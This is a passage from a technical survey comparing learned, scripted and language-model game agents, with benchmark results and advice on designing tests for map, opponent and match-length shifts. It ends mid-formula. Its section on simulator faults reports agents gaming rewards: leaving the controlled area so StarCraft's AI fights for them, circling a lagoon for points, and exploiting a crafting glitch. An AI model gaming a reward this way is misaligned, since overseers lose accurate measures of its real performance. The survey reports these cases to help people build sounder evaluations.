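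The amount of training doesn't seem to explain the pattern by itself. KakaoBrain trained each of its NetHack networks for 10 billion steps and still finished behind RAPH, which scored about a third as much as AutoAscend. But the winner in a given game can change as training improves. In Generals.io, Human.exe beat HASP almost every time, was nearly level with the 2025 agent and lost every game to the 2026 one. A stronger script might reverse the result again, so the learned agents' win applies only to these particular agents at this time.

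Contests can't isolate the cause of a win because the entries differ in many ways. AutoAscend and RAPH differed in their inputs, their knowledge of the game and the amount of work put into them. The NetHack organisers gave neural entrants working baselines, while teams writing scripts had to start from nothing. A contest also compares the best entry of each kind, and one unusually skilled team can decide the result. In the NeurIPS contests based on Neural MMO, a game with many agents in one shared world, the maps, tasks and opponents could all be new at once, so a ranking alone can't show which change caused an agent's trouble.

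A much closer comparison is possible in NetHack. The AutoAscend team suggested replacing the formula that scores the bot's 34 combat actions with a trained network. The rules for eating, exploring and healing could stay the same, and both versions could play the same dungeons with the same characters. Any difference in their scores would then come from how they fight.

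## Language models as players and as writers of scripts

A language model can play a game in three ways. It can choose every move itself, from a description of the position or a screenshot. It can write a script in advance that then plays without it. Or it can decide only which coded tool to use next, such as a routine that explores a dungeon level.

These uses make it harder to separate learned agents from scripted ones. The model is a trained network, but a script it writes is a set of explicit rules that anyone can read and edit. If an automatic process keeps revising the script after test games, the result is a programmatic policy, like the driving programs in TORCS. A model with coded tools is a hybrid, as RAPH was in the NetHack Challenge. Even a model that chooses every move needs a harness, the software that describes the game to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

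### AutoHarness

Language models often know roughly how a game works but still break its rules. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, report that illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, in one chess competition. They had the same model write code to prevent this. The code contains one function that proposes a move and another that judges whether a move is legal, and the model improves both in rounds:

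1. The system picks one of the versions written so far. It uses Thompson sampling, which favours versions that have done well but sometimes tries one with little record.
2. That version plays in ten copies of the game at once, for up to 1,000 steps, until it makes an illegal move or crashes.
3. The model receives up to five failed steps with their error messages and rewrites the code. If the code had approved a move that the game rejected, the model revises both functions. If the code had recognised the move as illegal, the model revises only the function that proposed it.

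The search ends when every move is legal or time runs out. In 145 text games, the finished code made only legal moves in test runs with new random seeds. When this code checked its moves, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56% and lost 38% of its two-player games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the version that Lou and colleagues call "harness-as-policy", the code chooses every move and no model takes part in the game. The search then has to reward good play as well as legal play, so it scores each version by

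$$H = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{after an illegal move} \\ 0.5 + 0.5\,r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the game's final reward, between 0 and 1. These are the average rewards on 16 one-player games:

| Agent | Average reward | Runs per game |
|---|---|---|
| Code policy, no model during play | 0.870 | 20 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 0.844 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the legality check | 0.745 | 20 |
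| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 | 20 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.635 | 10 |

The code policies have the highest average, but GPT-5.2 with high effort did better than they did in five games, worse in three and equally well in eight, so the two are probably about equally good. OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

The difference in cost is much clearer. The 240 runs with GPT-5.2 cost about $640, or $2.70 each, while the code policies cost almost nothing to run. This comparison excludes the cost of writing the policies, which took an average of 89 rounds of search per game.

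The finished policies averaged $H = 0.939$ in the search, which corresponds to a reward of about 0.88 if they made no illegal moves. Their test average was 0.87, so their reward fell very little when they played the same games again.

Lou and colleagues left two-player games out of this experiment because a good move there depends on how the opponent will reply. A program usually handles this by searching ahead during play, which requires a second program to predict each move's effect on the game. Lou and colleagues consider such a program hard to write for text games.

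### Code policies for web games

*Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents write policies for much more varied games, including platformers, racing games and card games. One agent adapts a game found on the web so that software can read its state and check whether a player has completed a task. Another, the Coding Player, writes one Python policy for the whole game and revises it after watching recordings of the policy's attempts. The policy reads named facts, such as the positions of visible objects, but may not read anything hidden from a human player, such as face-down cards.

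The test set has 50 games with 287 tasks. Jiang and colleagues compared the code policies with four of the cheaper vision-language models, which choose each action from screenshots while the game is paused. "Progress" is the share of a task the player completed, and the last column gives the best of the four models in each game.

| Game | Code policy, progress | Best of four models, progress |
|---|---|---|
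| SkyFyre II | 100% | 12% |
| Debbie's Diner Derby | 100% | 17% |
| Chess by Sparsh | 100% | 63% |
| Pigeon Ascent | 96% | 95% |
| SHIFT 2 | 37% | 65% |
| Petal Quest | 0% (no accepted policy) | 61% |

The code policies were ahead of the best of four models in roughly three-quarters of the games, even though choosing the best model separately for each game favours the models. In seven games the Coding Player produced no acceptable policy and scored zero. Including those zeros, its progress averages roughly 75%, compared with 63% for GPT-6.1 Sol, the best vision-language model on the test set, and 69% for people playing the games for the first time.

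But the code policies had several advantages. Like the Pac-Man behaviour tree, they read positions directly. They could play for up to 600 seconds, while the models had at most 100 actions. Most importantly, the Coding Player had already attempted the same tasks and revised its code after failures, whereas the models and the people were scored on their first attempt. Jiang and colleagues held the games out when training their own vision-language models, but not when the code policies were written.

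The information a policy can read also affects how well it plays. In a separate study of 20 games, the policies for *Where the Water Flows* and *Strike Force Heroes* solved no tasks at first because they couldn't read the terrain or the enemy soldiers. After the Coding Player requested and received this information, its policies solved four tasks in each game.

Writing a scripted policy with GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $11, and running the script cost $0.13 per hour of play. The same model cost about $55 per hour when it played from screenshots, so the script became cheaper after 12 minutes of play.

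### New seeds for the code policies

Jiang and colleagues reran their policies from new random seeds to collect training data for other agents. In the recordings they kept, the policies averaged 97.9% progress and completed 96.5% of the tasks. This suggests that a policy that works on one seed usually works on others. The figures don't show how often policies succeed in general, because they cover only tasks that a policy had already completed at least once.

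The difficulty of this test depends on how much a new seed changes. Two runs of the same policy differed in about 28% of their key presses, so the policies weren't replaying a fixed list of moves. But many web games have hand-designed levels, where a new seed presumably changes chance events but not the layout of walls and platforms, so CoinRun's new levels are a much harder test.

The 20-game study counted a task as solved only if a policy completed it from two seeds. With the strongest coding agents, the policies solved 82 of the 136 tasks that worked correctly. Failure on only one seed would show a weakness to new seeds, but the published totals don't separate it from failure on both.

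### NetHack with coded skills

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, the NetHack study mentioned earlier, introduces a library of 78 skills written in Python, such as exploring, fighting and picking up armour. A skill runs until it finishes or something unexpected happens, such as a loss of health, and then the language model chooses again. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* compares 14 models that played with single keystrokes, with skills, or with both.

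| Average over 14 models | Keystrokes only | Both | Skills only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game score | 84 | 291 | 318 |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

Skills nearly quadrupled the score and cut the cost by 86%, since one decision by the model can cover many keystrokes. The scores are still far below AutoAscend's median of about 5,300, although several of the 14 models are small.

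The study also tested Gemma-4-31B as the player with one family of skills removed at a time. Missing skills generally reduced performance less when the model could still use single keystrokes. A plain script has no such fallback in situations its author did not cover.

### Notes and tools saved from earlier games

A model can also build up its own library as it plays. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) froze the models' weights and let each model keep only the programs, instructions and notes it had written after earlier games. Each model played 41 sets of ten new NetHack games, studying the games and revising its files after each set. Every character was a Valkyrie, and each model began with an expert guide to the game.

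| Model | Average score, first three sets | Average score, last five sets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 2,000 | about 6,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 1,500 | about 1,900 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 700 | about 730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 680 | about 800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 570 | about 420 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 210 | about 120 |

All six models played the same ten dungeons in each set, but the dungeons changed between sets, so easier dungeons late in the experiment could have raised a model's score. Claude Opus 5.5's improvement still looks real, because easier dungeons would probably have raised the other models' scores too, and most of those barely moved. However, each model went through the process only once, so another attempt might turn out differently.

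One of its revisions was a rule to pray only through a control program it had made. It wrote the rule after a death in the second set, where it had tried to pray by sending raw keystrokes. In a later game, prayer healed the character, and that game ended with a score of 25,822.

AutoAscend, a script from 2021, averaged 8,556 points with a mixture of strong and weak characters in the imitation study by Piterbarg and colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged about 6,000 with a strong character in the study by Singh and colleagues. This suggests that the script is still ahead, but the scores aren't directly comparable because Singh and colleagues stopped games after two hours of play or 50,000 actions.

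Saved tools help only if the model uses them. In chess, GPT-5.6 Luna did not use its saved files in about 98% of the decisions where they were relevant. One GPT-5.5 agent repeatedly wrote itself an instruction to load its move-picking program immediately, but still used its first steps to list and read files.

### The harness is part of the agent

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", at a cost of $19,000.

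Both tests use the same model but give it different memory. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapter preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can build on earlier work.

The scoring method makes such differences larger. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for a completed level is found by dividing the human baseline's number of actions by the agent's and squaring the result, with a maximum of 1. An agent that completed every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score 63%. An agent that forgets what it has tried and repeats a few experiments therefore loses points even if it wins, and the gap between Astra's two scores doesn't show how many more games it could solve with the adapter.

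The harness can also decide which of two models looks better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard harness, well below the 30.2% of Claude Opus 5. With retained reasoning and condensed histories switched on, OpenAI's own test gave GPT-5.6 Sol 38.3%, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. (The title of OpenAI's post, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), describes a threefold rise, while 38.3 is almost five times 7.8, so these two figures may not come from the same set of games.)

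A fair comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor requires the same harness for both. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% mixes the two harnesses, and that the figures on the same harness are 62.7% and 7.8%.

The effect appears on more than one benchmark and with more than one company's settings. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu et al., 2026) tested agents on 20 text games with unfamiliar rules, such as an office game where stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. Each agent played every game five or ten times and could use what it had learned. Claude Opus 5 averaged 53.8 points in OpenCode, a general harness for coding agents, and 62.3 in Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 41.1 in OpenCode and 54.8 in OpenAI's Codex. Opus 5 led by almost 13 points when both models ran in OpenCode,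 but GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored one point higher than Opus 5 in OpenCode.

### New maps and changed games

A harness can contain so much knowledge of one game that it works like a script. In a test described by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet therefore objects to harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer.

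AutoHarness could easily have tested a less drastic change, because its 145 games include several versions of the same game, such as the board game Breakthrough on small, standard and large boards. But Lou and colleagues had the model write separate code for each version, so their results don't show whether code written for one board works on another. FunSearch's maze program shows that a language model can write code that carries over to a larger map.

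Li and colleagues tested a milder change on models that were still learning. In ten of their games, they kept the hidden rules the same and compared agents that met the same characters, objects or layout in every episode with agents that met new ones each time. The table gives the average gain per episode.

| Model, all in OpenCode | Same version each time | New version each time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
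| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Claude Sonnet 5 improved fastest when nothing changed, but was among the slowest to improve when details changed. Some agents kept choosing the same position on a menu after its contents had changed, which is the same mistake as tying a move to fixed coordinates on a map. Agents can also write rules that are too broad. After one failed attempt to combine ingredients, an agent added a rule to its instructions that excluded many other combinations, including one that would have worked.

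### Stronger opponents

Singh and colleagues also tested their agents at chess, Go on a 5 × 5 board and Hex on a 6 × 6 board. The agents learned from games against opponents of limited strength, then played opponents of similar strength and stronger ones in games that they couldn't learn from. These are two of the clearest improvements, from before the first revision to after the twentieth:

| Agent | Score against similar opponents | Score against stronger opponents |
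|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Go | 20% → 80% | 0% → 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hex | 40% → 77.5% | 28% → 78% |

In Go, Claude Fable 5 improved a lot against both groups of opponents, but its drop against the stronger group grew from 20 points to 30. In Hex, the drop disappeared. Across all the models, gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent, and some agents got worse. Claude Opus 5 improved a lot at Go, but its last revision introduced a faulty tool and its score fell sharply.

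The stronger opponents were the same programs at higher settings, such as Stockfish at skill level 12 instead of levels 3 to 8. They made fewer mistakes but followed the same plan, whereas the new scripts in SMAC-Hard followed different ones. The scores also measure the model together with its saved programs. For example, Claude Fable 5 wrote its own chess engine, but Singh and colleagues left it to future work to test what happens when such programs are removed or replaced. None of the groups trained an opponent to exploit a script that a model had written.

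### Longer games

None of these studies tested a finished script or a frozen agent on episodes that differed only in length. AutoHarness checked whether moves were legal over runs of 1,000 steps, but the game restarted whenever it ended, so a run could consist of many short games.

A model's script can depend on the time limit, just as a programmer's can. Singh and colleagues scored chess games as losses if they reached 300 moves, counting each side's moves separately. After losing a game this way, Claude Fable 5 changed its engine to value draws more highly as the limit approached. In a later game the engine held a drawn position until Stockfish made a mistake, and then won. The change is sensible under that rule, but if the number 300 is written into the engine, it will favour draws too early when the limit is longer.

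A model that plays move by move has a different problem. Its record of the game keeps growing, and the harness eventually has to shorten it. Jiang and colleagues varied how much of the record two models could see in games of at most 100 actions. Cutting the text from the full history to the last six steps raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's progress from 39.5% to 42.4% but lowered Qwen3.8-Flash's from 45.1% to 38.9%. Longer games would force more of these cuts, and such mixed results at 100 actions give little basis for predicting which models would cope at 1,000.

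## Designing the test

Suppose a studio has two agents for a strategy game. The learned agent trained on 32 × 32 maps, in matches of up to 1,000 steps, against copies of itself and a few scripts. The scripted agent's author tuned it on the same kind of map at the same match length. The next release will have longer matches, bigger maps and players with different styles, and the studio needs to know which agent to use. A tester can work this out in stages, and the early ones matter most because playing more games can't fix a badly designed comparison.

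### The claim and the training record

The tester should begin by writing down the exact claim. For example, it might be that the learned agent wins more often than the script when both are frozen and play on new maps of up to 64 × 64, in matches of up to 10,000 steps, against opponents that neither has met. To claim instead that the learned agent's performance drops less than the script's, the tester also needs both agents' scores from the original conditions. In either case, Wibowo and colleagues advise stating which parts of the game change, by how much, and whether the agents keep learning afterwards. The conclusion should then cover only those conditions.

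They also advise running a no-shift reference, which is the same set-up without the change. In their grid-world experiment, PPO agents whose view was displaced succeeded less often than PPO agents whose view stayed the same over the same episodes. Without that comparison, the displacement would look harmless, because the agents were still learning and improved slightly after it.

For frozen agents, the reference is a set of games played in the test software under the original conditions. If an agent does clearly worse in these games than it did at the end of training, something in the software has probably changed. The SMAC-Hard study reported no such check.

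The next step is to record the maps, opponents and match lengths each agent has already encountered, along with any recorded games it learned from. For a scripted agent, the script's author should supply this list, including opponents that prompted a new rule. These records can be incomplete. Witty and colleagues point out that an evaluator may have the game but not the agent's training episodes, so a position that seems new may have come up in training. Their altered Amidar boards avoid this problem because the normal game can't produce them.

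### Graded steps

To vary match length, the tester might run matches at 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the training limit of 1,000 steps. If the tester ran matches only at 10,000 steps, both agents could score close to zero, and the results wouldn't show at what length each one broke down or which was better at 2,000.

The ranking can also change between a mild shift and a severe one. The table gives success rates on Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand, from published results that Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed. The training figures are approximate.

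| Method | Training | Camera view changed, easy | Camera view changed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGQN | 89% | 73% | 51% |
| PIE-G | 86% | 71% | 16% |
| SRM | 67% | 61% | 13% |

SGQN and PIE-G scored almost the same in the easy test but were 35 points apart in the hard one. SRM lost the smallest share of its score in the easy test, about 9%, but lost about 81% in the hard one.

Maps and opponents have no natural scale like the number of steps in an episode, so the tester has to choose an order. Maps could run from new maps from the same generator, to larger ones, to maps from another generator or a human designer. Opponents could run from a familiar script with one altered setting, to a script with a different plan, to human players. The tester should fix this order before seeing any results.

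Some test values should fall inside the training range. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) separates interpolation, where test values are similar to those in training, from extrapolation, where they lie outside. For an agent trained with limits of 500 and 1,000 steps, a 750-step test is interpolation and a 2,000-step test is extrapolation. An agent that fails at 750 steps has a more basic problem than coping with longer matches.

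To sum up a whole range in one number, *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) uses the area under the score curve divided by the width of the range:

$$\text{average score} = \frac{1}{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}\int_{c_{\min}}^{c_{\max}} R(c)\,dc$$

Here $c$ is the condition, such as the match length, and $R(c)$ is the score at that value. Suppose an agent wins 80%, 70%, 40% and 20% of its matches at 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the training length. The plain average is 52.5%. The area, with straight lines between the points, gives 43%, because more than half of the range lies between 5 and 10. If most real matches will be short, both figures give too much weight to long ones, so the tester should also report the separate scores.

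### Three changes, eight conditions

Testing each change separately can miss what happens when they occur together. A factorial design covers every combination. With three changes, each either absent or present, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions. These are invented win rates for the studio's two agents:

| Longer match | New map | New opponent | Learned agent | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 80% | 65% |
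| Yes | No | No | 77% | 63% |
| No | Yes | No | 76% | 62% |
| No | No | Yes | 74% | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 48% | 60% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 71% | 58% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 70% | 57% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 42% | 55% |

No single change costs the learned agent more than 6 points, and it stays well ahead of the script each time. A tester who stopped there would recommend it. But a longer match on a new map costs it 32 points and puts the script ahead. If the two losses had simply added up, the learned agent would have lost 7 points. The other 25 are the interaction, which is the effect of the longer match on a new map minus its effect on a familiar one:

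$$(48 - 76) - (77 - 80) = -25$$

This difference is zero for the script. The learned agent's interaction could arise if its memory becomes unreliable after 1,000 steps. That would hardly matter on a familiar map, because the network has already learned the layout, but on a new map the agent needs its memory to find its way back.

Testing only the condition in the last row would also be misleading, because the script leads by 13 points there, but the learned agent wins more often in six of the eight conditions.

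The size of an interaction between two changes depends on the scale. Suppose an agent scores 80, either change alone cuts the score to 40, and both together cut it to 20. The combined loss is 60 points, which is less than the 80 points from adding the separate losses, so the changes interact when losses are measured in points. There is no interaction on a proportional scale, because each change halves the score whether or not the other is present.

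Agents have trouble with new combinations of familiar values. Kirk and colleagues describe an agent trained with varying friction at normal gravity and with varying gravity at normal friction. If a test reduces both, the agent has trained on each value but never on the two together. *Contextualize Me* (2022) tested two agents on such combinations, one of which was given the values of the game's settings as input. Both did fairly well within their training range and some way beyond it, but neither handled the new combinations reliably.

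A full design with four levels of each change would need 64 conditions. A smaller design with 14 conditions would test the eight combinations at one moderate level, such as five times the training length, and then the two remaining levels of each change separately.

The tester also needs a game whose settings can change one at a time. Kirk and colleagues note that a purely random generator doesn't allow this, because a new seed changes everything about the level at once. They favour games in which the researcher sets the important features and the generator fills in the rest. MiniHack, a toolkit for building small NetHack levels, works this way. Without such control, a "new map" may also differ in other ways, such as the tougher monsters in the ViZDoom experiment.

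### Separating map size from match length

Larger maps usually make matches longer. Suppose a typical match takes 800 steps on a 32 × 32 map and 1,600 on a 64 × 64 map, because the armies have farther to walk. The learned agent wins 80% of matches on the small map and 57% on the large one. The drop in win rate could be due to the size of the map or to the additional 800 steps, which make the match longer than any in training.

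To separate them, the tester needs long matches on the small map and short ones on the large map. Doubling the strength of each side's base would lengthen a match. Starting the two sides closer together would shorten one. The results might look like this:

| Map | About 800 steps | About 1,600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 80% | 60% |
| 64 × 64 | 77% | 57% |

In this invented case, the agent loses 3 points from the larger map and 20 from the longer match. More training on large maps would help mainly by giving the agent practice at long matches, which it could also get on small maps.

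Each of these adjustments changes more than the length of the match. Stronger bases, for example, also reward patience, which might suit one agent better than the other. Lengthening the match in a second way, such as playing two rounds without resetting the agent's memory, provides a check. If both methods lower the score by about the same amount, length is probably the reason.

The timing of the agent's mistakes also helps show whether map size or episode length is the problem. If it is map size, the agent should make serious mistakes more often on the large map from early on. If it is length, the error rate should be about the same on both maps until around step 1,000 and then rise.

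Changing the opponent can also lengthen matches, since a defensive player takes longer to beat than a reckless one. The tester should therefore record how long matches last in every condition, as well as the time limit.

### Matching the contestants

If one agent sees more of the game or has more time to choose each action, it may win for reasons that have little to do with whether it is learned or scripted. The tester should keep the agents' information and decision time as equal as possible.

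If the script reads enemy positions from the game's variables, the network should receive them too, but neither agent should see units that the rules hide. Where equal inputs aren't practical, the tester can train a second network on the script's inputs to see how much of the performance gap between the agents comes from the difference in inputs. Researchers did this in Karel with a restricted view.

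The agents should act equally often. In a game that runs at 60 frames per second, a script that acts on every frame makes 60 decisions a second, while a network that acts on every fourth frame makes 15. The script could win fights just by reacting faster. Both agents also need the same hardware and the same time limit per decision. The tester should count how often each agent exceeds that limit, since larger maps can slow a planner down.

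Tuning effort is harder to equalise, because nobody can say how many hours of a programmer's work equal an hour on a GPU. But the tester can give both teams the same practice maps, opponents, number of trial matches and deadline, then report how many hours each team worked and how much computing it used.

The script also needs an author who is trying to make it win. If a team improves its learned agent for a year and leaves the script unchanged, the result mostly reflects that year of work. HASP's contrasting results against two scripts in Generals.io show how much the outcome depends on the script's quality. If the learned agent's team may fix weaknesses found in practice matches, the script's author should be allowed to do the same. If the team enters the best of ten training runs, the author should be able to try ten versions of the script.

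### Keeping maps and opponents held out

The studio needs three separate sets of maps and opponents. The agents train on the first, both teams use the second to compare versions, and nobody uses the third until the agents are final.

The simplest way to hold out maps is to reserve some of the generator's seeds for testing. Kirk and colleagues think all reinforcement learning work should do this, even when it isn't about generalisation. But they consider it a weak test if the agent trains on all the other seeds, because it does little more than rule out memorisation. A harder test is to reserve a whole type of map, such as every map with islands. A mirror image of a training map should count as a training map.

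The tester should reserve whole families of opponents for the final test, such as all checkpoints from one training run or all settings of one script. Members of a family may play almost identically, so putting one in training and another in the final test would make the test too easy.

Repeatedly using a held-out set to choose between agents can inflate the reported score, even if no agent trains on the set. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of an agent on the same 100 held-out maps, playing one match on each, and every version has a true win rate of 50%. On average, the best of the 20 will win about 59 matches by luck. If the team picks that version and reports its score, the report will overstate the agent's win rate by about 9 percentage points. On fresh maps it will win about half its matches, and the team may wrongly conclude that the agent handles new maps poorly.

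This error favours whichever team tries more versions. If one team picks the highest-scoring of 100 learned checkpoints and the other picks the higher-scoring of two scripts, and all of them are equally good, the chosen checkpoint will score about 62% on average and the chosen script about 53%.

The tester can easily generate new maps by drawing new seeds after both teams have handed in their final versions. New opponents are harder to obtain, so the tester should keep a few that neither team has seen and log every use. Once a team has changed its agent in response to a result, the maps and opponents that produced it belong in the practice set.

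### Building a pool of opponents

A useful pool of players includes scripts, other trained agents and people. Scripts are cheap and repeatable, and programmers can give them plans that training might never produce, such as hiding until the enemy splits up. Other trained agents can find strategies that nobody thought to write, but they should come from separate training runs, preferably with different rewards or methods. People adapt during a match and try odd things, but they are slow and expensive, and Witty and colleagues note that they may play for novelty or fun instead of points.

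The mix of opponents affects an agent's average score. If eight of ten opponents are variants of one early attack, the average mostly measures how well the agent defends against that attack. Averaging scores within each family of similar opponents, then across families, reduces this problem. The tester should also publish the score against each family, because an agent that beats seven families and always loses to the eighth has a weakness that players may find.

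Human players and other agents can supply starting positions for a test. Witty and colleagues had four people play 30 games of Amidar each, then took positions from 75 of the longer games, every 100 steps from step 100 to step 900. The agent under test played on from each position. They did the same with positions from five other trained agents, and left out an agent's own positions when they tested it.

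In a long match, an agent may lose after step 3,000 because it plays late positions badly or because its earlier play left it in a bad position. The final score doesn't distinguish these causes, but starting the agent from sound late positions that other players reached could. If it does well from them, its earlier play is the more likely cause of the losses.

### Reference agents

To interpret a score of 30% on new maps, the tester needs to know what an agent with no skill and a good agent could each score there.

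Random play provides a baseline for judging an agent's skill. The tester has to run it in every condition because its score can change too. For instance, a longer match gives a random player more time to score points by chance.

To estimate the highest reward an agent could earn under the changed conditions, researchers often train a new agent directly on them, as Witty and colleagues did in Amidar. Their new agent earned 94% of the original agent's normal reward when the board had an additional line, and 74% when one enemy started farther along its path. On boards with one to four of the five enemies missing, it earned only 14%. Fewer enemies should make the game easier, so most likely that agent didn't learn to play well, and 14% is very unlikely to be the most an agent could earn there.

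In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) built small versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout and made 60 variants of them. In many, they added random noise to the probabilities that decide what happens next, so the game occasionally jumped to a state that no legal move could produce. One agent trained in the ordinary game and another in the noisy game, and both then played the noisy game. In several cases the agent trained in the ordinary game scored higher, even though the other agent had trained under the test conditions. Bono and colleagues compare this to learning tennis indoors, away from the wind.

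The effect also appeared with more meaningful changes. Agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ones. In one Pac-Man maze, though, the agent trained under the test conditions did better.

Bono and colleagues looked for an explanation in what the agents had tried during training. Agents that trained under the test conditions tended to come out ahead when the two had explored different combinations of state and action. When both had explored much the same ones, the agent from the ordinary game did as well or better. (The paper also reports correlations of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong, but by its own definitions these have the wrong sign for this account.)

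The main experiments used tabular learning, which stores a separate value for each combination of state and action, and trained each agent for only 1,000 episodes. Bono and colleagues leave open whether the conclusions extend to deep networks. QMIX's result against five zealots in SMAC-Hard suggests that they sometimes do, since teams trained against the default enemy did better against the new scripts than teams trained against those scripts.

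An agent trained on the changed conditions is a useful reference but not an upper limit, because training may not find the best possible policy. The tester should train the reference agent several times and also continue training the original agent under the new conditions. The best possible score is at least as high as the highest score reached by any agent, including a script retuned by its author.

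### Faults in the simulator

Part of an agent's score may come from a fault in the game. If the fault is absent from a new map, the score will fall even if the agent's real skill hasn't changed. If the new map introduces a fault, the score may rise.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts, many first-hand, of AI systems that behaved in ways their developers hadn't expected. Because the researchers chose the accounts for being surprising, they show what can go wrong but not how often.

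In early work on SMAC, a script earned the score credited to the learned agents. The reward was rising and training seemed to be going well, but when the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the units had learned to run out of the area in which the networks controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over and did the fighting. The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary.

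A simulated game of hide-and-seek at first had no boundaries, so hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. After the researchers added boundaries, hiders learned to push ramps through the outer wall at a corner, and seekers learned to ride on top of boxes. If a tester moved the runaway hiders to an enclosed map, their score would collapse, and the tester might blame the unfamiliar layout rather than the loss of room to run.

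A learned simulator can have faults of its own. An agent trained inside a neural network's imitation of *Doom* found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing, which doesn't work in the real game.

Other cases come from the way a game awards points. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. In a longer episode it could presumably keep collecting points, so it might seem to cope well with the extra length. A Minecraft agent learned to click on a recipe and close the menu at the right moment, which made an item appear without being crafted. The agent was rewarded for the item but couldn't use it.

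The SMAC case shows why the tester should watch recordings, including some of the highest-scoring matches in each condition. Automatic checks can record which program issued each command, raise an alarm if a unit leaves the map or an object vanishes, and compare the score with a separate measure of success, such as whether the boat finished or the crafted item works. Long runs by random and idle players also reveal games that freeze and counters that overflow.

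The tester should write down in advance which behaviour counts as exploiting a fault in the game. Hiding from an enemy that has stopped searching may be fair play, while pushing a ramp through a wall probably isn't. The rule must apply to both learned and scripted agents, since a programmer can also write a script that relies on a fault without realising it.

Repairing a fault changes the game, so an agent that relied on the fault faces a shift that the tester didn't plan. Both teams should have time to retrain or revise their agents before the tester restarts the test and scores the agents again under the original conditions.

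## Measuring degradation and searching for failures

After the test, the studio has a score for each agent in each condition. It can summarise those scores in several ways, and which agent looks best may depend on the summary it uses.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Which agent plays better after the change? | Score after the change |
| Which agent loses more points? | Drop |
| Which agent keeps a larger share of its score? | Retention |
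| Which agent does best in its own worst condition? | Lowest score over all tested conditions |
| How long does each agent last in a long match? | Survival curve |

Two driving methods from the CARLA results that Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed illustrate the disagreement.

| Method | Training | Easy weather | Medium weather | Hard weather | New roads | Average of the four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
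| SRM | 92 | 90 | 63 | 45 | 13 | 53 |
| DrQ | 38 | 32 | 22 | 23 | 16 | 23 |

In hard weather, SRM did worse than DrQ on both drop and retention but still scored about twice as much. DrQ's lowest score was higher than SRM's, 16 against 13, although its average was less than half of SRM's.

The lowest score is also partly due to luck. If an agent's true win rate is 50% in all eight conditions and the tester plays 100 independent games in each, the lowest of the eight results will average about 43%. The tester should therefore replay the worst condition on new maps and report the second result.

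For long matches, a survival curve lets a reader look up the share of runs still going at any match length.

When the tester controls when the change happens, Fujimoto and colleagues recommend running each agent twice with the same random seeds, once with a change partway through a series of episodes and once without it. In a deterministic game, the two runs are identical until the change, so any later difference comes from it. They add up these differences and rank the agents by the total. But the total measures only how much an agent's scores dropped, so an agent that scored zero throughout would rank above one that fell from 90 to 80, even though their protocol describes the higher-ranked agent as performing better.

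### The shift adaptation score

The shift adaptation score of Wibowo and colleagues is for agents that go on learning after the change. It first puts performance on a scale from 0 to 1. It then combines the average before the change, $Z_{\text{pre}}$, the average over a fixed period after it, $Z_{\text{post}}$, and the value at the end of that period, $Z_{\text{end}}$. The two averages give an adjusted score:

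$$Z_{\text{final}} = Z_{\text{post}} - \frac{1-Z_{\text{post}}}{2-Z_{\text{post}}}\,(Z_{\text{post}}-Z_{\text{pre}})$$

The full score is

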